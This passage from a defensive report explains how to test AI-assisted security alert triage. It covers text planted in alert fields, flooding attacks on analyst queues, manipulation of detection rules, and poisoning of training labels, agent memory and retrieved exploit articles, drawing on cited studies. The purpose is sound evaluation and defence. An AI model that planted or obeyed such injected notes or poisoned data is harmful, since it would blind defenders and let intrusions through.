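The tester starts by putting a harmless, unique marker in every field an attacker can write to and sending the markers through the real pipeline. The tester then searches the model's input for the markers to see which fields reach the model and whether the pipeline has shortened or altered the text. This is quick and often leaves fewer fields to test further.

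Next, the tester runs each attack with and without planted text to measure the text's effect. The claim limits the total miss rate, so attacks that the system closes without planted text also count as misses. The comparison should cover each writable field, each kind of text and each task the system performs. With the three fields in the example claim, four kinds of text and three tasks, there are 36 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 2% for each combination takes 149 attacks without a failure. The same attacks can be reused across combinations, for a total of 5,364 runs per type of attack. At $0.11 per alert, the cost of Tsegai and colleagues' agent, those runs would cost about $590.

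Only the system as the SOC will use it needs the full set of runs. Smaller runs with each defence switched off in turn show which defences help. Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest that some may do harm. A SOC should drop a defence that adds false alarms without stopping attacks.

The tester starts with fixed texts because they are cheap. If the system passes, the tester brings in an attacker who uses the strongest model available to revise each text after it fails. The example claim allows 500 versions of each attack, so 149 attacks could take up to 74,500 runs. That would cost about $8,200 at the same price, plus the cost of the attacking model. The tester should report the share of attacks that succeeded within 1, 10, 100 and 500 tries, because a single figure doesn't show how quickly that share rises.

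The feedback a tester gets between tries should match what the claim assumes an attacker would see. If the claim covers an attacker who owns a copy of the product, the tester can develop misleading texts on a copy with ordinary settings, then use the best ones once each against the SOC's own configuration. This shows how well the texts transfer to the SOC's configuration, which matters more to such an attacker than success on the copy.

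Testers also need to run every version of the system on cases without planted text, both real attacks and harmless alerts. A defence that makes the model treat everything as suspicious will pass all the tests above but take up the analysts' time. The harmless cases should include some that resemble planted text, such as a user agent string that identifies a company's own scanner, or a command in which an administrator really did write a ticket number.

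Summaries need a different measure from verdicts. For each case, the tester lists in advance the facts an analyst must learn from the summary, such as the successful request and the commands that followed. A summary that omits any of these facts fails, regardless of its label.

The same method works for breach reports, although none of these experiments used them. A regulator can copy past reports with known outcomes and plant text in the company's description in some copies and in an attached ransom note or scam email in others. It then compares the summaries and referrals for the original reports with those for the altered copies. Attachments need particular care because software can extract text from them that an officer never sees on the page.

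Cover stories are harder to judge in a breach report, because a company may legitimately say that it has contained the damage. The system fails the test if it presents an unsupported claim as an established fact. In the earlier case of the guessed password and the scam emails, the referral to the cyber team depends on the break-in. Suppose the company mentions the break-in once but otherwise describes the incident as routine phishing. A summary that repeats "routine phishing" and omits the break-in fails, even if every sentence in it comes from the report.

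## Testing the allocation policy against floods and chosen attacks

A triage system can judge every alert correctly and still let an attack succeed, because analysts may not reach the right alert in time. The allocation policy is the rule that divides analysts' time among alerts. An attacker can defeat it by choosing attacks whose alerts analysts seldom open, or by flooding the queue. Neither method requires planted text, so the tests described so far would miss both.

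### A game with two types of alert

Suppose a SOC receives two types of alert, A and B, and has time to inspect only one type each day. An undetected attack that raises type A alerts does 10 units of damage to the company, and one that raises type B alerts does 4. Inspecting the type of alert that an attack raises always stops it. If the SOC inspects A every day, it prevents the more damaging attack, but an attacker who knows this will use the other one and do 4 units of damage each time.

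The SOC can do better by choosing at random. If it inspects A with probability p and B the rest of the time, the expected loss is

10(1 − p) from an attack of type A, and 4p from an attack of type B.

The attacker will choose whichever is larger. That choice is the attacker's best response, meaning the move that does best against a given policy. Inspecting A more often lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

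10(1 − p) = 4p, so p = 10/14 = 5/7.

The expected loss is then 4 × 5/7, or about 2.86, whichever attack the attacker chooses.

An attacker who always chose B would soon face a SOC that always inspected B. If the attacker instead chooses A with probability 2/7, the SOC loses 2.86 on average whichever type it inspects. The SOC's 5/7 and the attacker's 2/7 form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither can gain by changing its own behaviour alone.

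The SOC could publish its probabilities without increasing its average loss, but it has to keep each day's choice secret. An attacker who learned the choice in time would always use the other type, raising the average loss to 5.71, which is worse than inspecting A every day. The probabilities also have to be right. If the SOC tossed a fair coin to choose, the attacker would choose A and cause an average loss of 5.

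Suppose the attacker adds so many harmless type A alerts that a day spent on A now catches only half of the attacks there. If the SOC still inspects A with probability 5/7, which it worked out for a normal day, an attack of type A causes an average loss of 10 × (1 − 5/14), or 6.43. The SOC's best reply is now to inspect A every day, which still leaves an average loss of 5.

### What the published models assume

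Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to more realistic numbers of alerts in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, which studied alerts about misuse of medical records. In their Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a policy first and the attackers respond to it. The defender cannot foresee how many false alerts will arrive, but in a related talk, *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Laszka (2017) gave each type of alert a known probability distribution for that number.

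*Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, 2017) presents a model for assigning alerts to analysts, developed with the US Air Force. The Air Force's systems generate millions of alerts a day, and thousands remain after automatic screening. The model gives each analyst a speed and a level of skill against each kind of attack. It also requires a plan that people can carry out. An analyst who needs 0.4 of a shift for each alert can finish only two, so a plan that gives them 2.5 on average won't work. In randomly generated games with four types of alert, the defender lost 7.52 on average under the calculated policy. The defender lost 9.09 when analysts took the highest-priority alerts from the most critical bases first, and 9.65 when alerts were assigned at random. Both simpler methods overprotected some systems and neglected others.

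*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) again uses hospital records. On a working day, staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open records about 1.8 million times and set off more than 30,000 alerts. The model's policy puts the alert types in a random order each time and limits the effort spent on each. The model has many potential attackers, whereas Schlenker and colleagues' model has one.

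Tong and colleagues let the game run over many periods, so the attacker can respond to a growing queue. *SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022) keeps that game but uses a different method to learn a policy.

| Model | What the attacker knows | How many harmless alerts arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Laszka and colleagues | The policy | A random number, with known probabilities |
| Schlenker and colleagues | The policy, and the usual number of alerts | A fixed number, taken from past averages |
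| Yan and colleagues | The policy | A random number, with known probabilities |
| Tong and colleagues | The policy, the alerts still waiting and past inspections | A random number, with known probabilities |
| Chavali and colleagues | The same | The same |

The attackers in these models know a great deal but have little or no power to create decoys. Yan and colleagues put the chance that someone manipulates the number of alerts at almost zero, because the effort would outweigh the gain from a few undetected violations. That is plausible in a hospital, where an employee would have to open thousands of records under their own name, but not for a public web server, where a program that guesses folder names can set off hundreds of alerts a minute. In Tong and colleagues' model, attackers can add alerts only by launching more attacks, each at its full cost.

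The hospital model also depends on punishment. With 90 inspections, less than a quarter of the average number of alerts, the auditor's loss fell to zero because no potential violator still had a reason to try. For example, an employee who would gain 10 from looking at a record and lose 15 if caught has no reason to try once the chance of being caught passes 40%. An intruder in another country who loses nothing when caught will keep trying unless being caught is certain, if we ignore the small effort each attempt takes. So a SOC should not expect its policy to deter intruders as the hospital's policy deterred staff.

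### Finding a policy by adding best responses

The two-type game has only two fixed policies for each side. With seven types and thousands of alerts there are far too many to list. Tong and colleagues use the double-oracle method, which builds up a short list of the policies that matter:

1. Start with a few policies for each side, such as spreading effort evenly.
2. Calculate the expected loss for every pairing on the lists, and find the equilibrium of this small game.
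3. Find the attacker's best response to the defender's equilibrium policy, searching beyond the list. Do the same for the defender. The programs that search for best responses are the two "oracles".
4. Add the new policies to the lists and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when neither side's new policy does appreciably better than its current one.

In the two-type game, suppose the SOC's list starts with "always inspect A" and the attacker's with "always attack A". The loss is zero. The attacker's best response is to attack B, and adding this to the attacker's list raises the loss to 4. The SOC's best response is then to inspect B, which completes both lists. The equilibrium now has probabilities 5/7 and 2/7, and the search ends because neither side can improve.

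In a realistic game, no program is guaranteed to find the best response. Tong and colleagues train neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which one network proposes actions and another estimates how good they are. Their searches ended within 15 rounds. But a search also ends if the attacking network fails to find a good attack, and the resulting policy then looks safer than it is. A tester should therefore attack the finished policy with a program that someone else built.

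Chavali and colleagues' results suggest that the learning method matters. Their method rewards the networks for varying their actions as well as for performing well. On network data, it cut the defender's loss relative to Tong and colleagues' method by 20.75% with 500 inspections per period, 17.14% with 1,000 and 4.54% with 1,500. The paper's headline figure of "up to 30%" comes from a case in which the defender assumed the attacker's budget was twice its real size.

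### Seven attacks against Suricata's priorities

Tong and colleagues tested their policy on alerts from Suricata, a free program that compares network traffic with a set of rules. The traffic came from a 2017 dataset recorded on a network of ten ordinary desktops and five attacking laptops. They divided time into half-hour periods and kept seven types of alert and seven attacks, including password guessing, port scanning and an attack on a web application. A defender with 1,000 inspections per period had to divide them among about 91,800 harmless alerts and any the attacks raised.

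The learned policy did about 50% better than spreading inspections evenly across the alert types. Following Suricata's own priorities did worst, which the paper attributes to their predictability. Two of the seven alert types had top priority, and together they produced an average of 48,100 harmless alerts per period. A defender with 1,000 inspections who worked in order of priority would never reach the other five types. Four of the seven attacks raised no alerts of either top-priority type, so an attacker could use any of those four without risk of detection.

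The chance of catching an attack also depends on how crowded its type is. If analysts inspect n of the N alerts of one type at random, an attack that raised k of them escapes with probability of about

(1 − n/N)ᵏ

The web attack raised six alerts, all of a type that also had about 1,600 harmless ones. Spreading 1,000 inspections evenly across alert types gives that type 143, which catches the attack about 43% of the time. Giving it 500 would raise that to about 89%. Unlike a fixed order, a policy based on current alert counts can take advantage of a type that happens to have few alerts.

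The learned policy did only about 5% worse when the defender overestimated or underestimated the attacker's budget by half. This supports using such a policy even though nobody can measure that budget well.

The shortage of analysts in this test was partly artificial. Ten desktops produce far fewer harmless alerts than a company does, so Tong and colleagues multiplied the average number of each type by 100. Without the scaling, there were only about 918 harmless alerts per period, and a defender with 1,000 inspections could have checked them all. Some scaling was reasonable, but the scaled alerts kept the pattern of a very small network. The simulation drew the counts from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events. A Poisson count with an average of 1,600 falls within 5% of that average about 95% of the time. On a real network, a single badly written rule can double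 the number overnight, so the queue was easier for the learned policy to predict than it would have been in a SOC.

### Flooding a staffing policy for the US Army

*Two Can Play That Game* is the most thorough test of flooding. It evaluated the learned policy for allocating reserve analyst time described at the start of this report. Researchers had developed the policy with the US Army Research Lab, and US defence agencies were considering it for their SOCs.

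The simulated SOC's regular analysts could clear 1,920 alerts an hour, barely more than the average of 1,919 that arrived. For each two-week period, the defender also had 28,800 spare inspections and could use up to 2,400 of them an hour. The SOC considered an average wait of up to one hour ideal and anything over four hours unacceptable. It equated these limits with backlogs of 1,175 and 4,350 alerts.

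The policy's designers had trained it against random surges. The red team replaced those with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to choose when to send extra alerts. This attacker had access to the defender's policy, the backlog size and the remaining reserve. The researchers ran each contest 500 times.

| Attacker | Extra alerts over two weeks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budget, with a daily limit | 28,800, at most about 2,057 a day | The wait never passed two hours |
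| Equal budget, no daily limit | 28,800 | The wait stayed within two hours for 97% of the time and never passed three |
| 10% more, with a daily limit | 31,680, at most about 2,262 a day | The wait passed four hours in 22% of hours |

An attacker with the same budget as the defender failed, even when it sent all its alerts in the first few hours. With 10% more, it used up the defender's reserve before the two weeks ended, and the backlog then stayed high. The extra 10% was 2,880 alerts, or about an hour and a half of ordinary traffic. The whole flood added less than 5% to the number of alerts the SOC normally receives in two weeks.

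Such a small flood could have this large an effect because the regular analysts can clear only one more alert an hour than arrives. Once the reserve is gone, they would need 2,880 hours, or about four months, to clear 2,880 extra alerts. A SOC with more spare capacity would recover faster, so testers should use the real difference between its capacity and the rate at which alerts arrive.

The red team then looked for assumptions in the design that an attacker did not have to follow. An analyst the SOC calls in must work at least 15 minutes, so the defender could add inspections only in blocks of 60. The designers had assumed that extra alerts also arrived in multiples of 60. When the attacker sent them in multiples of 30, the wait rose past four hours in 12% of hours, even with a daily limit on the number of alerts.

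This worked because a few extra alerts made the policy use more of its reserve than it needed. Suppose every 30 alerts made it release a block of 60 inspections. It would use the extra 30 to shorten a backlog that was already acceptable, and 14,400 alerts would exhaust the reserve. An attacker with 28,800 alerts would then have half of them left to use against a SOC with no reserve.

The researchers repaired the policy by adding runs of this attack to its training, an approach similar to the double-oracle method. The new policy let the backlog grow a little larger before calling anyone in, and it kept the wait within two hours 95% of the time. A new learning attacker found no way to beat it, and neither did attackers that sent alerts in smaller batches, down to one at a time.

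### Why relative budgets decide the outcome

*Two Can Play That Game* also explains these results with a theorem. Let X be the number of spare inspections and Y the number of extra alerts the attacker can send. The theorem assumes that the regular analysts work at a constant rate.

If Y is no larger than X, the defender can protect itself by setting a backlog threshold B and adding one inspection for each alert above it. This rule never adds more inspections than the number of alerts the attacker has sent, so with equal budgets the defender cannot run out first. Only ordinary random variation can then push the backlog above B, and the theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of that.

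If Y exceeds X by more than 4,800, no policy works well. The attacker sends 2,400 extra alerts an hour for 14 hours, a total of 33,600. The defender's whole reserve can clear 28,800 of these, and the regular analysts will almost certainly clear no more than another 590. That leaves 4,210 alerts, close to the four-hour limit of 4,350.

The strength of the first guarantee depends on B. The paper measures the defender's result by the worst hour, on a scale from 0 for a backlog of 1,175 or less to −1 for 4,350 or more. If f(B) is the cost of a backlog of B on that scale, N the number of hours and μ the number of alerts the regular analysts clear in an hour, the expected result is at least

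(1 − f(B)) × (1 − 1/B)^(Nμ/B) − 1

The published theorem has a plus sign in the first bracket, but the paper's proof and worked figure require a minus. With B at 1,500, the formula gives about −0.3. The second factor is about 0.75, so the theorem guarantees only a three-in-four chance that the backlog stays below 1,500 for the whole two weeks, though the real chance may well be higher.

The theorem covers neither of the two successful attacks. An attacker with 10% more alerts has an advantage of 2,880, which falls between the two cases. The attack in batches of 30 avoided the one-for-one accounting because the learned policy spent more inspections than the attacker sent alerts. The simple rule resisted that attack without retraining, probably because it waits until the backlog passes B. A more aggressive version of the rule, which cut the backlog to 1,175 each time, ran out of reserve.

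A test result such as "the policy withstood a flood" is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the flood and of the reserve. The SOC in the example claim can handle 600 escalations a day, 91 more than it normally receives. If an attacker's extra alerts add 200 escalations a day, the backlog grows by 109 a day and reaches 763 after a week. If analysts take cases in order of arrival, a newly escalated attack then waits more than a day, even though the system's miss rate, measured one alert at a time, has not changed.

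### Do real attackers know this much?

Few intruders are likely to know a SOC's policy, let alone its backlog. In Tong and colleagues' model, a less informed attacker can do no more damage than a fully informed one. But planning for a fully informed attacker can miss chances to stop attackers who aren't considering the policy.

The two-type game shows how much loss this could cause. Suppose a share s of attackers are naive and always choose type A because it is worth more to them, while the rest know the policy. Inspecting A every day stops all the naive attackers and loses 4 to each of the others, so the average loss is 4(1 − s). The random policy loses 2.86 on average to both kinds of attacker. Inspecting A every day is therefore better if more than 2/7 of attackers (about 29%) are naive.

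Tong and colleagues found the same effect in a second test, on credit card fraud. Against an attacker who just targeted the most valuable frauds, Yan and colleagues' method beat Tong's by 8% with a small inspection budget and by 13% with a large one. But an attacker who planned more carefully could make the results of Yan's method nearly 18% worse. In the Suricata test, Tong's policy did best against simple attackers as well.

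A SOC usually faces both well-informed and naive attackers, and the mix can change once a weakness becomes known. A reasonable compromise is for analysts to spend most of their time on the alerts with the highest avoided loss per hour and a fixed share on alerts chosen at random from the rest. In the two-type game, a SOC that inspects A six days in seven loses 3.43 against a well-informed attacker and 1.43 against a naive one. A tester can report both figures for any policy, and the SOC can decide how much more loss to accept against one kind of attacker to reduce its loss against the other.

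Some recent work on related problems examines the attacker's knowledge. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), on decoy placement, identifies as a key concern whether Stackelberg policies still work when attackers cannot observe them. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) studies players who act on mistaken models. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) treats ranking as a decision under uncertainty, in part because some detections are less reliable than others. But an unreliable detector is a different problem from an opponent, because its errors do not become more common when someone notices them. None of these papers replaces the 2018 evaluation as a test of flooding.

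### What the simulations leave out

Nobody ran these policies in a working SOC. The Army simulation used realistic arrival rates and allowed for absent analysts, but it gave every alert the same inspection time. That is reasonable for a quick first look, but in a longer investigation an attacker can choose alerts that take an hour to rule out. 100 of those use as much analyst time as 600 ordinary alerts that take ten minutes each. A flood test should therefore measure both the number of alerts the attacker causes and the analyst hours they take.

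The simulation also measured waiting time, not whether analysts recognised an attack when they reached it. Tired analysts may look less carefully during a flood, so a policy that keeps the wait under four hours could still miss attacks. On the other hand, real analysts may notice that thousands of alerts have a common source and close them together, which most of these models do not allow. A tester can learn which effect is larger only by running a flood with real analysts, ideally in an exercise that includes a few recordings of real attacks.

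### Explaining a random choice to an auditor

Suppose the SOC inspects A, an intruder uses attack B, and the company loses its customer records. Saying that the computer drew a random number will sound like a poor excuse, even if the policy was the best one available. Random choices are even harder for a regulator to justify, because two people whose data leaked in similar breaches may feel entitled to the same treatment.

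Setting limits on the randomness is part of the answer. Yan and colleagues' method lets an organisation require that some types of alert always come before others. A SOC could investigate every alert on its most valuable servers and choose at random only among the rest. It should record the probabilities before each draw, along with the random number and the result, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation. The auditor can check whether the SOC followed the policy and whether the policy was reasonable, instead of judging the policy by one day's poor results. These records need protection, since an intruder who could read the draw in advance would do better than against a fixed rule.

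The other option is to accept a simpler policy. In the Army simulation, the simple backlog rule performed worse than the learned policy against an equal-budget attacker with no daily limit. The wait sometimes rose above three hours but stayed within four. *Two Can Play That Game* nevertheless calls the rule a competitive candidate for deployment and cites earlier research in which people were more likely to trust and adopt simple decision aids, even when better ones were available. The rule is also supported by a proof and withstood the batch attack that defeated the first learned policy. These seem good reasons for a SOC that has to explain its decisions to prefer the rule, unless the learned policy does much better on the SOC's own data.

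### When AI investigates every alert

The allocation policy still needs testing even if an LLM agent investigates every alert. The agent keeps attackers from hiding in a type of alert that would otherwise go uninspected, but analysts have limited time for the cases it escalates, and the budget for running it is also limited.

At the false-alarm rate that Tsegai and colleagues measured for their agent AIDA, the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would have at most about 127 escalations. Analysts who can handle 600 would have room for about 470 more, compared with 91 under the example system, so an attacker would need about five times as many convincing alerts to overwhelm them. The benchmark's harmless alerts were very uniform, so the real margin could be much smaller.

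Greater accuracy cannot remove this limit, because the attacker can send real attacks as decoys. A few hundred clumsy attempts to log in with stolen passwords deserve escalation, even if the attacker doesn't care whether any of them succeeds. A perfectly accurate agent would pass them all to the analysts, but the SOC would still have to decide which to investigate first, and an attacker who could predict that order could exploit it.

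Computing cost creates a second queue. A program that sends 500 requests a minute could set off 720,000 alerts in a day if each request raised one. At AIDA's cost of about $0.11 an alert, investigating them all would cost about $79,000, while sending the requests would cost the attacker almost nothing. Any SOC would set a spending limit or group similar alerts. A spending limit means choosing which alerts the agent skips, so the two-type game applies again, with money as the limited resource instead of analyst hours. Grouping is cheaper and stops crude floods, but an attacker can vary the requests so they no longer match, or make the real attack look like part of a group the agent has already dismissed.

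A tester should therefore run two kinds of flood against an agent-based system. The first sends many easily triggered alerts to test spending limits, grouping and delays. The second sends fewer alerts, which the agent ought to escalate, to test the analysts' queue.

### Running the test

The tester first replays each attack on the list against a copy of the SOC's systems and records which alerts the attack raises and how many. The tester then uses these records and the allocation policy to calculate the chance that an analyst opens at least one of those alerts in time, and reports the lowest chance for any attack, weighted by the damage the attack would do. This step does not require an attacker that learns, and it would have exposed the weakness in Suricata's priorities.

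The tester should next try floods of several sizes. Since the Army policy went from success to failure with a 10% change in the attacker's budget, the sizes should include some just below and just above the SOC's spare capacity, as well as the largest the claim allows. The tester should send each flood all at once, in daily portions and as a steady trickle. A few real attacks should arrive during and after every flood, because an intruder may wait until the reserve is gone. For each real attack, the tester should measure how long the first alert waits before an analyst opens it, because the average wait across all alerts can look acceptable even when alerts from real attacks wait much longer.

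The tester should then list every fixed number and convenient assumption in the design and try to exploit each one. These may include block sizes, shift changes, the hour at which the policy updates and the rule for grouping alerts. The designers of the Army policy had a good reason to add inspections in blocks of 60, but they wrongly assumed that attackers would send alerts in the same blocks.

Finally, a learning attacker searches for weaknesses that nobody thought of. If it finds one, the SOC retrains or changes the policy, and the tester runs both the old attacks and a newly trained attacker against the new version. If none of 500 independent runs violates the limit, the chance of a violation in any one run is probably below 0.6%, but this estimate applies only to that attacker in that simulation.

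A regulator can use a simpler version, adding batches of invented reports to a copy of its queue and checking whether serious cases still get their first assessment within seven days. Companies can be punished for misleading a regulator, so the random checks of closed reports suggested earlier may deter misleading reports as well as detect them, as they did in the hospital model. If a company would gain 10 by understating a breach but lose 90 if caught, a 10% chance of a check that always exposed the truth would be enough to remove the incentive.

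## Testing the data the system learns from and looks up

A flood of false alerts does no further damage once analysts have cleared it. But if the team gets tired of the noise and switches off the rule that raised those alerts, the attacker gains a lasting advantage, because a real attack months later may raise no alert at all. The tests described so far would miss this because they all use a system whose rules, training data and reference lists stay fixed.

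In a working SOC, today's decisions change the data the system later learns from and looks up. A closed alert may become a training example, a noisy rule may get an exception, and an agent may save a note about one case and read it during another. An attacker who poisons any of this data once can affect many later cases.

| Data | Who can alter it | How long a change lasts | Test that reveals it |
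|---|---|---|---|
| Closures used as training labels | Analysts, and anyone who can mislead them | Until those cases leave the training data | Retrain with and without the suspect cases, then replay known attacks |
| Rules switched off or narrowed | The team, under pressure from anyone who can trigger alerts | Often years | Run a real attack against each retired rule and each exception |
| Trusted addresses | Administrators, and whoever takes over a listed machine | Until someone removes the entry | Launch a known attack from each listed address |
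| Case notes and agent memory | Analysts, the agent, and anyone whose text the agent saves | Until someone deletes the note | Plant a false note and count the later decisions it changes |
| Threat-intelligence feeds | The publisher, and anyone whose reports it accepts | Until the entry expires or the publisher corrects it | Add a false report to a copy of the feed and replay past cases |
| Vulnerability scores | The scoring body, and anyone who can create the signals it counts | Days to months | Change a score in a copy and see which cases move |

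A list of trusted addresses can cause a SOC to miss attacks. A SOC that ignores alerts triggered by its own vulnerability scanner will also ignore an intruder who takes over the scanner. An entry for a supplier's cloud server becomes dangerous when the supplier gives up the address and someone else rents it.

### Getting a rule switched off

Suppose a team retires any detection rule whose precision, the share of its alerts that come from real attacks, falls below 2%. One rule raises 100 alerts a month, 5 of them from real attacks, so its precision is 5%. If an attacker triggers the rule another 400 times that month with harmless requests, its precision falls to 5 in 500, or 1%, and the team retires it even though it still catches the same five attacks.

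If a rule raises a real alerts and h harmless ones, and the team retires rules below a precision of t, the number of extra triggers x that the attacker needs is given by

x > a/t − (a + h)

Here that is 5/0.02 − 100 = 150, so 151 would be enough. Spread over a month, 151 is about five a day, far too few to exhaust the analysts.

The cost rule used earlier would keep this detection rule running, because a 1% chance that an alert is real is well above its threshold of one in 10,000. But the team's hours are also limited, and at ten minutes each, 500 alerts take 83 hours instead of 17. Prophet Security's vendor-commissioned survey suggests that such pressure is common. It found that 40% of respondents had disabled a detection rule, or considered doing so, because they lacked the resources to investigate its alerts. Because that figure includes teams that only considered it, it doesn't show how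 much detection SOCs have lost.

Teams narrow a detection rule more often than they retire it, by adding an exception for whatever triggered it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced these exceptions through nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force three years after being added. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique. Of the 329 techniques, 84 were covered by only one rule.

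An exception helps an attacker who can meet its conditions. An ordinary program could meet 64.1% of the exceptions based on a file's path by using the right filename. Another 33.0% required permission to write to a protected folder. An attacker could therefore trigger a rule repeatedly with a harmless program, wait for an exception to be added, and then give the malicious tool the same name. Nothing in the study suggests that attackers caused any of these exceptions, and a SOC's private rules may have a different history.

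For each rule, the tester should run the attack it was written to catch, altered to meet each of the rule's exceptions in turn. The tester should start with broad exceptions that match on a filename alone, in rules that nothing else duplicates. Before retiring a rule, the team should check whether other rules would have caught the real attacks it caught. If they would have, retiring it does little to weaken detection.

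### When closures become training labels

Microsoft's triage model, described by Freitas and Gharib, learns each week from the grades that customers' analysts give to incidents. Before replacing the old model, Microsoft checks that the new one's quality is within a few percentage points of the old one's. This check protects against a sudden failure but is weak against poisoning. The test cases come from the same pool as the training cases, so a model scores higher if it repeats the analysts' mistakes. The model could also lose one percentage point of quality a week, pass every comparison, and be ten points worse after ten weeks.

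Some systems apply a single judgement to many cases. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes DeepCASE, which groups similar sequences of events so that analysts can label a whole group at once. DeepCASE cut analysts' workload by about 90% in its reported evaluation. The survey also notes that an attacker could theoretically exploit DeepCASE by inserting events. One wrong label could then apply to every later sequence that falls into the group.

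Learning from closures can cause misses even when nobody interferes. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) used analysts' decisions at a large company's SOC to rewrite an LLM agent's instructions. For each of four kinds of alert, the agent learned from 100 past alerts and was then tested on 150 later ones. REFINE accepts new instructions only if the agent escalates every past alert that analysts escalated. On the later alerts, the agent caught every threat in three of the four groups, but only 80.7% of the threats among alerts about suspicious programs. With no learned instructions, the same agent caught 77.3% of the threats in that group, more than the 49% and 58% caught with two other learning methods.

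Chen and colleagues assume that no attacker has manipulated the past alerts. If one has, REFINE's strict condition offers limited protection, because it too treats the analysts' decisions as the right answers. REFINE does draw fresh examples from the latest period each time it relearns, so a bad label eventually drops out, but this also means that an attacker who can influence the latest period has less old evidence to outweigh.

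Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) tested deliberate poisoning in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*. They trained two small language models on invented alerts about suspicious programs, 850 harmless and 150 malicious, holding back a tenth for testing. For the poisoned versions, they added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled harmless.

| Model and training | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | Alice's malicious alerts called harmless |
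|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained for the task | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained for the task | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

The paper presents this as a blind spot for one user in an otherwise improved model, but the figures also fit a simpler explanation. The untrained Qwen model's 17.3% and the poisoned models' 82.7% add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the untrained model called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert harmless. The paper gives no miss rate for other users' malicious alerts, so readers can't rule this out. The experiment does show that a badly damaged model can look like a large improvement to a team that compares only overall accuracy with the old model's 18%, but it is weaker evidence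 that 100 false labels can create a blind spot for one user.

A tester can look for a narrow flaw by changing only the user, machine or program name in known attacks and checking whether the verdict changes. This test covers only the names the tester thinks to try.

### False notes and false write-ups

An LLM agent may keep notes between cases. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models an agent that writes to its memory at the end of each session and reads from it before the next. Suppose an attacker plants text in a user agent field claiming that the address belongs to an approved scanner, and the agent correctly escalates the alert but saves the claim as a note. The note may still change the agent's next decision.

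*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into three steps. The agent has to store the false information, retrieve it in a later case, and act on it:

chance of success in one later case = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

In an invented example, an agent has a 50% chance of storing an attacker's note, a 40% chance of retrieving it in a later case, and an 80% chance of then changing its decision, so the attack has a 16% chance of succeeding in that case. A study that measured only the last step would report 80%, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against reading such figures as the success rate of the whole attack. But a stored note can affect many cases. Over ten later cases, if each is independent, the chance that the note changes at least one decision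 is about 49%, almost the same as the chance that the agent stored it. Controls on what an agent may save are therefore especially valuable.

Attack success rates vary with the agent and the attacker's access. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of 50.46% across two agents, with higher rates for agents that read and write memory more freely. It also reports that existing defences against prompt injection gave incomplete protection. According to *MemPoison* (2026), simple attacks often fail because the software that selects what to remember filters them out. These are laboratory results for general AI agents, so a SOC has to measure its own rates. The tester should record all three steps separately, because a note that the agent stores but does not retrieve this month may be retrieved after the search software changes.

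Agents also look things up in collections that other people write. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) gave security agents access to 8,651 articles on how to exploit vulnerabilities and planted false ones, each of which took 30 to 60 minutes to write. A typical false article admitted that a vulnerability existed but claimed that some other protection made it impossible to exploit in practice. The agents in the study were trying to break into test targets, not triage alerts, but a triage agent that believed the same claim might close an alert about a real attack because the attack seemed bound to fail.

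Park and colleagues tested false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities on Claude Opus 4.6. The model rejected the claims about three well-known vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, and adopted the claims about seven that became public after its training ended. It rejected the claim about another recent vulnerability, in Redis, using what it knew about that software. They conclude that an agent resists a false claim when it can check the claim against code or its own knowledge. This is plausible, but they categorized the claims partly by whether the model adopted them, so the categories are not an independent prediction of which claims it would adopt.

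Telling the agent to separate claims it could check from claims it could not reduced its adoption of false information from 100% to about zero in five test challenges. Each challenge gave the agent other evidence to use. Retrieving several articles also helped, provided a correct one existed. A week-old vulnerability may have no correct article, and an attacker can publish several false ones that agree with one another. A SOC can check the articles by trying the exploit on a copy of its own server.

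### Threat reports and vulnerability scores

Threat-intelligence reports describe attackers' methods and list addresses and files to watch for. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) estimates that an engineer needs two to ten days to turn one good report into working detection rules, which explains why teams want a language model to do it. The engineer is also the person most likely to notice that a report makes no sense, so automation removes that check unless something replaces it. *AuthRank* (2025) proposes scoring each source's credibility, which helps against unknown publishers but helps less when someone has deceived a trusted one.

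A false report that lists a widely used cloud service as hostile causes false alarms, which may lead the team to distrust the feed or add a broad exception. One that describes an intruder's tool as ordinary administration software may directly cause missed intrusions. The closest measurement of this second effect is the experiment with false exploit articles, which did not involve triage.

Vulnerability scores affect how urgently a team treats an attack on a particular weakness. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a known vulnerability within 30 days. More than 170 experts developed it, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). In *Dependabot helps users focus on the most important alerts* (2025), GitHub announced that developers could use EPSS to rank warnings about their software. A change to one score can therefore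 affect many organisations at once.

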